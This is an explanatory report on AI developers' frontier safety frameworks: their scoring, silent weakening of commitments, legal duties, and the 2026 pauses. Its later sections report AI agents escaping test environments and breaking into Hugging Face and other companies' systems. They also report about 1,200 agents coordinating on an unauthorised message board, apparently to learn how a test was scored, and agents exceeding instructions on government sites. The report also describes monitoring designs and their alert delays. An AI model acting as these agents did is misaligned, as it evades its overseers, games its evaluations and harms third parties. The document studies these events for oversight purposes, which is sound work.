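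The clause makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. An attacker needs only one unguarded model, so a second may add little danger. But a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to take more risk of losing control, because each risky system raises the total risk. If two companies each run a system with an independent 10% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%.

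Meta built a similar comparison into its 2025 thresholds, which depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Meta's model would no longer meet that test once a rival's model could enable the same catastrophe. Google DeepMind also warns in its framework that one company's precautions do much less good if others don't adopt them.

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy bound it regardless of what its rivals did, but some of its promises now depend on their actions. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor near that level has strong safety measures, it promises to match or exceed those measures, and to delay if necessary. If Anthropic has close rivals and at least one of them lacks strong safety measures,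 which may be the most likely situation, it makes no firm promise but says it would strongly consider pausing.

Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Gan's race model only partly supports this, because in the model a lab that nearly stopped while its rivals raced on still reduced the probability of catastrophe.

### How twelve frameworks scored

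In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions.

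Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. On transparency alone, scores ranged from 0% to 77%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the problem can't fully explain the low scores.

The assessment came out in December 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework were current. Its scores therefore don't apply to the Anthropic text described above or to the second framework that OpenAI published in 2026.

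All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Without a stated limit, it is hard to say whether a company has exceeded it. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and most promised to develop protections later instead of describing them in advance. Their plans for loss of control consisted mainly of open research questions.

The scores rate documents, so a careful company could score badly because its framework is short, and a company could score well by promising things it never does. The assessors work for SaferAI, a nonprofit, and used a standard that members of their own team had helped write. They published their reasons, so readers can see the basis for each score. The top and bottom scores give little sign that ambition makes frameworks weaker, since Anthropic, which scored highest, expects to build something close to superintelligence, and Cohere,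 which scored lowest, has declared no such aim.

### How the promises became legal duties

Companies began writing safety frameworks voluntarily. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the EU. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must address internal use as well as public release. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

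The maximum fine is small for these companies. Meta plans capital spending of about $1 million every four minutes in 2026. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it more than the fine. But punishing companies for breaking promises also gives them a reason to promise less or write more vaguely, because the law lets them set most of the thresholds themselves.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as High for hacking, and its framework seemed to require safeguards against such a model itself misbehaving, which the group said were missing. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The framework mentions such autonomy when it describes the risk, but not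 when it lists the required safeguards, so both readings are possible.

SB 53 requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, so SSI would probably be exempt.

In the EU, the AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, still has these duties and must show in some other way that it complies. The AI Act allows much larger fines than SB 53, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

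### OpenAI's two frameworks

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which now serves as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it must have under the EU code. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

The new document applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the older one starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. It divides loss of control into three tiers. At the second, a model can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that read its written reasoning. At the third, it outperforms the best human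 experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is escaping control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

OpenAI also accepts more procedural duties in the new document. It will report serious incidents to the authorities when the law requires it, review the framework every year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

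Several of OpenAI's strongest promises remain only in the Preparedness Framework, including the explicit halt to development at the Critical level and the detailed thresholds for automated AI research. This older framework also covers internal agents more broadly than the new one, which applies to internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. SB 53 seems to treat that danger as one example of the internal risks a company must manage, so the new framework's scope may be narrower than the law's.

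OpenAI's clearest promise to stop on the way to superintelligence is in its older framework, which it did not designate as its legal framework. A California regulator would therefore probably find it easier to penalise OpenAI for a late incident report than for training a Critical model without adequate safeguards. The company could still face consequences for misleading the public about the older framework, and its Safety and Security Committee could order a halt.

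## How safety promises change between versions

A company can also rewrite a promise to stop before having to keep it. Anthropic did so in February 2026, and by July Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had replaced the frameworks they published in 2025. Companies usually explain a revision in a blog post or a list of changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of each revision a reader could learn about from the explanation alone.

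### Counting changed commitments

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 framework texts from twelve developers. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, one commitment at a time. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, so both "we must" and "we may" count. A present-tense description, such as "we test every model", counts as the strongest kind.

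For each commitment in the older text, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Commitments that appeared only in the newer text were recorded as additions. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. For example, replacing "we will" with "we may" is material, but replacing "we will test" with "we will evaluate" is not.

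Zhu then classified a change as announced if someone who had read only the company's explanation would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partially announced if the explanation identified the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but didn't make clear what had happened to it. It was silent if the explanation identified neither.

The silent revision rate has two forms. M is the number of material changes in a revision, P the number partially announced and S the number silent:

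strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

OpenAI replaced the Beta version of its Preparedness Framework with version 2 in April 2025, making 42 material changes. It announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and did not announce the other 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is 24/42, or 0.57. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 10/42, or 0.24.

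Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made the company's commitment to outside testing conditional, and none of the twelve items in its changelog covers this change. In the Beta version, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. Under version 2, it uses outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Mowshowitz warned readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete.

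OpenAI added ten new commitments and materially changed 32 old ones, weakening or removing 30 of those. Yet its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised "stronger requirements". Both could be true, because the count gives every commitment equal weight. AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the new version "clearly better" than the old one, partly because it put more emphasis on the risk of models misbehaving inside the company. But the review also found the proposed safeguards against that risk worryingly weak, and called the framework "totally inadequate", especially on this point.

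### Weaker promises, vaguely described

xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The gap between the two figures, about a third of all the changes, consists of those that companies partially announced. In most of these cases, they pointed readers to a group of commitments and left them to find the change themselves.

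Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure exaggerates the decline somewhat. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened even if the company strengthened one part of it and weakened another, and without these mixed cases the share is 70%. The 306 changes also exclude 173 new commitments. If those are counted as strengthening changes, the share falls to about 48%.

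Companies seem to describe weakenings of their promises more vaguely than strengthenings, but they don't seem to leave them out much more often. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. The difference on the strict reading appears in seven of the eight revisions, though four of the eight contained four or fewer strengthenings.

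One innocent explanation is that people who write changelogs record the changes they intended and overlook the rest. That would explain why some changes go unlisted, but it wouldn't obviously explain why changes that weaken a promise are left out more often. Zhu thinks the pattern better fits an organisation that describes its improvements more fully than the promises it weakens. Zhu doesn't conclude that the organisation means to mislead, since the writers may be enthusiastic about the new parts.

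### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic made the largest revision in the study on 24 February 2026, when it replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Of the revision's 86 material changes, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were additions.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model became capable enough to need stronger security than the company had in place, and to delete the model's weights as a last resort. Version 3.0 has no such general promise. Anthropic announced this loosening and defended it at length. Even so, 58 of the 86 changes counted as silent under the strict reading, and 27 under the lenient one.

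Anthropic did not disclose that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards. It also moved its security audit commitments to a separate compliance document without telling readers of the announcement where they had gone. Zhu counted more than 14,000 words in the company's explanation but only three separate items.

Anthropic gave several reasons for giving up the broader promise. It had hoped a model crossing a danger threshold would prompt governments and rivals to act, but the thresholds proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory trial had finished, stronger models were available. American politics had also moved towards competitiveness and away from regulation.

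Anthropic also doubted it could meet the security standards it expected to need for later models. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company could have technically kept its promise by defining the future standards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it said that would defeat the purpose.

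Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the competitive argument more bluntly when he told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement of risk. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, the company might have to stop for years, so they were under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He didn't think they had made any unreasonable decisions so far. But Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years, and he wanted to change the policy before then.

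This is a good argument against a rule that heavily penalizes the people who measure a danger for finding it, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the rule. Anthropic could have given the decision to people whose jobs and shares didn't depend on the answer, although they would have needed access to secret research.

Karnofsky also doubts the usual account of the race as a collective action problem, in which everyone might be better off slowing down together. Anthropic describes its difficulty this way in its new policy, but he thinks some companies not far behind would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the terms of the 2013 race model, a leader can't make such companies more careful by being careful itself, and they may not want even a mutual slowdown.

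### The dispute over trust

Few of the best-informed critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy unchanged. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked the company for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises, but argued that it had still broken them. Because people had relied on those promises, he argued, breaking them made it harder to trust Anthropic in future and for labs and governments to coordinate.

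Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz also quotes an old exchange in which someone doubted that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the doubter plainly hadn't read them. Habryka nonetheless thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it.

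Anthropic's defenders point out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The policy also had an escape clause, which the company widened over time. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. So the promise was already conditional before 2026, but strict safeguards were the default and Anthropic needed a reason to relax them. Now weaker safeguards are the default, and Anthropic adopts stricter ones mainly if it has a clear lead or its rivals do the same.

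GovAI's researchers were at first rather negative about the revision but became more positive as they studied it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. But they worried that other developers would weaken their own promises and cite Anthropic's example. They also said that if regulation is the only remedy for competition, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

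Anthropic replaced the pause promise with Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had misjudged the political environment, but argued that the new commitments still had "some heft". Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters on 6 October, almost three months before the target date.

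Those goals are easier to meet than a promise to stop, partly by design. Karnofsky compares them to a runner's goal of a personal best, which leads to a faster run than the goal of a world record. The comparison works for safeguards that engineers can improve step by step, but less well if a model is dangerous below some minimum level of protection, because progress towards that level would not make the model safe.

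Mowshowitz promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety measures could catch up. It is too early to tell how long or costly the pause will be, but Anthropic was clearly able to hold back a release without its old promise.

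### A missing number and 57 additions

Google DeepMind made a smaller revision in September 2025 that bears more directly on superintelligence. It changed one of its danger thresholds, which covers AI that speeds up AI research, and said it had "sharpened" its definitions. In version 2.0 of its framework, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". In version 3.0, the model must actually have been used this way, and progress must be substantially faster than "historical rates".

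Under Zhu's rules, dropping an example introduced by "e.g." isn't necessarily a material change. The other edits matter more. "Historical rates" could mean the last three years or the last thirty, so staff have more room to decide that progress isn't unusually fast. Without the word "can", DeepMind could have a model capable of greatly accelerating research but not count it as crossing the threshold until the acceleration happened.

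In the same revision, DeepMind let the danger from competitors' models influence its own release decisions. It had previously said it would update its safety cases through adversarial testing, but now said it might do so if necessary. None of the 17 weakenings was fully announced. DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

Meta's revision of 7 April 2026 is the main contrary case. It added 57 commitments, far more than any other revision, and strengthened 13 while weakening 11. Its strict silent rate was still 67%, but most of the changes Meta didn't identify were additions, so a high rate can mean that a company didn't point out its new promises.

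Meta did announce the most important weakening of its safety promises. The day before it launched Muse Spark, the model that Wang later said had raised safety concerns in training, it changed its rule for models at its High danger level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The timing looks convenient, but the change may have had little practical effect, because both versions required Meta's staff to reduce the danger to a moderate level before release. The new version also requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack.

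### Is superintelligence the reason?

Zhu's counts give little evidence that companies aiming at superintelligence weakened their safety frameworks more than other companies did. We would expect such a difference if that aim made companies abandon their promises.

| Company and date of revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
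| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025–2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No explanation published |

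Naver, a South Korean internet company, is the most useful comparison because it has not declared superintelligence its goal. It weakened 11 commitments and strengthened 4, close to the study's average proportion. It had planned to evaluate its AI systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold, but replaced this with criteria based on how people would use a system. The comparison is rough because Zhu had only an English summary of Naver's first framework.

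Microsoft also weakened more of its safety promises than it strengthened, but it had announced its superintelligence team three months earlier, so it is a poor example of a company that isn't pursuing superintelligence. One of the changes seems to come from regulation rather than from that pursuit. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. In its changelog, it said only that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The EU's Code of Practice requires a review at least once a year, which is less often than Microsoft had voluntarily promised.

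A framework's age may matter more than the company's ambition. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs in 2023, before any other company in the table, and have since weakened the largest share of the promises they revised. Perhaps they promised too much because nobody yet knew what would be practical, which is roughly Karnofsky's explanation. They were also among the companies closest to their own thresholds, so keeping their promises would have become difficult sooner.

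Superintelligence probably does play a part in that second possibility. A promise to pause barely restricts a company while its models are weak. Anthropic gave up its promise when it expected to reach, within about two years, a threshold for AI that could dramatically speed up AI research. Any software company would dislike a rule that might close its main product line for years, but one that wasn't trying to build such powerful systems would be much less likely to face that rule.

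### How far to trust the counts

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. A Claude model helped with the first round, and Claude models did the independent checks, so Anthropic's own AI helped judge Anthropic's revisions. Zhu read each disputed case and made the final decisions, but had also designed the rules.

The checks were reassuring on whether a change was material and which way it went, but less so on whether a company had announced it. On that question, two further Claude models agreed with Zhu at only about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion is 0.667. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

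The lenient rate was also sensitive to these decisions. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate drops to 49% if a whole section of a framework counts as one change. With only eight explained revisions and no figures for other industries, it is hard to say whether AI companies are unusually bad at this.

Weaker wording in a safety promise doesn't prove that a company's practice has weakened. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company might improve its internal procedures while simplifying its public document, or do the opposite. A revision may also correct a badly designed promise. Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart unless the company lists what it changed and why.

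### Making companies list every change

Zhu proposes legally requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment, and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. California's SB 53 already requires a company to publish a justification when it materially modifies its framework, and the EU code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, but a company can satisfy both requirements with a general statement. The strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had.

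In a June 2026 changelog entry in its compliance document, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its threshold for automated research "to better reflect the underlying threat model". It did not say whether the revision made the threshold easier or harder to cross, which Zhu's proposal would require it to disclose.

A redline, which is a copy of the new text with every edit marked, comes close to meeting the duty. Anthropic has published one for each revision after version 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself. Zhu traced the first of these, from 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Someone who read only the two written summaries would have missed two of them. But the redline didn't make clear which way those two changes went, and an important change to a single word can be hard to spot among ten pages of minor edits.

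A duty to list the changes would take a company little work, since its staff have both texts and know what they meant to change. The company would also have to keep old versions public, because readers can't check the list without them. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance document, and Meta once replaced its framework without changing the version number. In the replacement, Meta deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models covered, so the framework no longer applied to a model that only equalled the best in the world.

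A complete list wouldn't stop a company from weakening its promises. Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause if its list had contained 86 entries instead of three. The company would also decide which changes were material, a term SB 53 doesn't define, so a regulator would need to check the list occasionally. The EU's AI Office is well placed to do this because companies that have signed the code must send the office each new version within five working days.

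## What companies did when their models became dangerous in 2026

In the second half of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, and both companies stopped or delayed some of their work. Only an emergency like this shows what a company will give up for safety, beyond the promises readers can see in a list of changes.

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | What continued | Who outside could check |
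|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | Some work resumed quickly, some took weeks | Work without such tools | METR, at OpenAI's invitation |
| OpenAI, August | The break-in, and signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, with no end date for the largest run | Smaller training runs and tests | Readers of OpenAI's own figures |
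| OpenAI, September | An agent escaped from its test environment | Training, testing and tool use of the latest models | 20 September to 1 October | ChatGPT and the service for developers | Readers of OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, by its own account | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and existing models | Possibly its embedded evaluators |
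| Anthropic, November | Weak filters against misuse | General release of new frontier models | Until the filters improve | Existing models | Anyone, because a release is public |
| Anthropic, November | The risk of AI rapidly improving itself | Use of each new frontier model for research on stronger ones | 14 days per model | Other internal uses | Possibly its embedded evaluators |

### An unwatched model

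In July OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

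OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. In its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated its monitoring on the models its staff used and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered riskiest. It hadn't covered every run in which a model could use tools. If a company bases its precautions on its estimate of a model's ability, it will leave the model unguarded whenever that estimate is too low.

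Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon let models run code again under tighter restrictions, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

### The August pause and the price of monitoring

On 7 August OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Earlier that week, members of its technical staff had said at a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and put its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs had produced better evidence that its models were aligned.

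OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. The framework already covered some internal use, but July's accident happened during a test and involved a model that no customer had used. OpenAI wanted the new version to combine monitoring, alignment and security throughout training.

In the new monitoring, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated reviewers, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written out. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they are expected to pause the activity. A dangerous agent could therefore keep working for about an hour.

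OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. If 1,000 chips are running monitored models, OpenAI needs about 200 more for the monitoring, or a sixth of the combined total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is somewhat too high even for a cluster that only runs and monitors these models.

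Over time, the monitoring could slow OpenAI more than the pause did. A ten-week training run made up entirely of monitored inference would now take twelve weeks on the same number of chips, so each such run would lose two weeks, as much as OpenAI lost in August. The real loss is probably smaller, because only part of a run is inference and OpenAI can buy more chips.

The restrictions on Astra mattered less to OpenAI's research as a whole, because work on other models expanded to fill most of the gap.

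### Astra goes on sale

In September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It had launched the model by 11 September, at most five weeks after the first warning. Customers used it so heavily that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

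If the required safeguards were ready, the launch was consistent with OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI itself judged whether they were, in the same weeks that it was calling the framework out of date.

The warning about Astra led OpenAI to tighten security and slow the release based on preliminary evidence, before Astra had caused any known harm. Without a public launch date to compare with, outsiders can't tell how many weeks OpenAI delayed the release.

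### The second escape

On 20 September an agent working on an information-search task got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside OpenAI. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that this time the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, but it still abandoned the training run and planned a new one with more alignment work.

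The system that trained this model already penalised such escapes, but the model escaped anyway. The stronger isolation that OpenAI had introduced after the Hugging Face incident also failed to prevent the escape, as Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The August changes therefore helped OpenAI notice escapes more clearly than they helped it prevent them.

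OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing training of its latest models. Hours earlier it had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that in one incident, agents took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The incidents did not appear to expose any non-public information.

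Government pressure doesn't explain the pause very well. Lawmakers were urging AI companies to slow down, but President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Customers could still use ChatGPT during the pause, so OpenAI lost research time but not much revenue. The company had been short of computing power two weeks earlier, and if it could use the idle research chips to serve customers, the pause would have hurt it even less.

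OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it resumed after eleven days. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If OpenAI keeps these measures, they will continue to restrict training long after the pause.

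### Arguing that a training run is safe

OpenAI also began to use safety cases, which engineers have long used for nuclear plants and aircraft. The developer states a claim, such as "this training run cannot cause serious harm outside the company", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The smaller claims might be that the model can't reach the internet, that staff would notice if it did, and that they could stop it in time. OpenAI's September guidelines would apply this method to every frontier reinforcement learning run. The company now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

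The September escape shows both the value and the weakness of this method. A safety case written in August would probably have wrongly relied on the new isolation. If it had also required working alarms and a quick way to stop the run, the mistake might have done little damage. But a company that writes and approves its own safety case can overlook the same flaw twice. OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead this work, soon after publishing the guidelines.

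The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, doubts that safety cases are the right way to set the pace of AI development for now. It would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator could measure computing power more easily than it could determine whether a model is safe, although a cap would restrict careful research as well as careless research.

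### Anthropic changes its mind

Anthropic had similar accidents in the summer, when Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. It found three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and two of the affected companies didn't notice until Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused training it considered inessential.

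On 14 August the company argued in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since OpenAI had just announced a pause.

By the end of November, Anthropic had decided that its safeguards were not good enough for the next generation of models. Amodei (2026) announced the three measures in the table in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage that sets most of a model's weights, to improve its alignment methods and the security of those weights. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei reserved the right to delay further if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

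The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams building stronger models to areas such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Six weeks of work by 100 people equals nearly twelve years of work by one person, so the delay could improve safety even if it barely changed when dangerous models arrive.

The pause in general releases is the easiest measure to verify and the most likely to cost Anthropic sales. But on its own, it would let the company keep using a powerful new model for research while nobody else had it. The 14-day wait partly addresses this. During the wait, Anthropic will not use a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). The company calls this an experiment. Amodei recommends that the law require an initial wait of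 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as the one Anthropic has imposed on itself.

Amodei still rejects a general halt, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian governments might then build powerful AI first. He prefers what he calls a race to the top, in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. There is some evidence that this happens. After he committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators with access much like an employee's, Altman called it "a great idea" and promised to do the same, although OpenAI's first programme fell short of that.

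Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the strategy does more harm than good, because rivals join the race to superintelligence and copy safety practices that he considers far too weak.

The delay may also have been good for business. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, and that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its allies. One rise in the share price isn't enough to tell whether investors valued the caution or simply expected it to cost little. Still, executives at other companies will have noticed that slowing down did not hurt Anthropic's share price.

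### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the AI Futures Project estimated that the pause in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks that figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

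The two assessments are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's next product may well arrive six weeks late, but its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so pretraining should produce a better model if it starts in January than it would have in November. Progress towards dangerous abilities depends on the whole research effort, most of which continues.

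For the same reason, the group thinks the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it for as long as AI is taking over AI research. The wait would apply to each new model, and the delays would add up. The group's median forecast is that these waits would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, the first delay would be about two months and the second about three and a half to five months.

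These forecasts are very uncertain, and the one for a 60-to-90-day wait generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. The group thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, and it wants companies to pause AI research now while governments seek an international agreement. Readers can disagree with that and still accept the group's main point about Anthropic's measures, that a modest rule applied to every model can gain more time than a single longer pause.

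### What Alexandr Wang asked for

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity might not keep control of AI that improves itself without limits. Two days earlier, an Anthropic mathematician had announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to Lichtenberg, Wang thought models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that the remaining obstacles were practical, such as specialist know-how and experiments.

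Giella reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, used Wang's warning to argue for banning superintelligence, though Wang did not call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. She co-sponsors a bill that would ban superintelligence and freeze work on very large models until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill had not passed committee when Faisal (2026) described it in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*.

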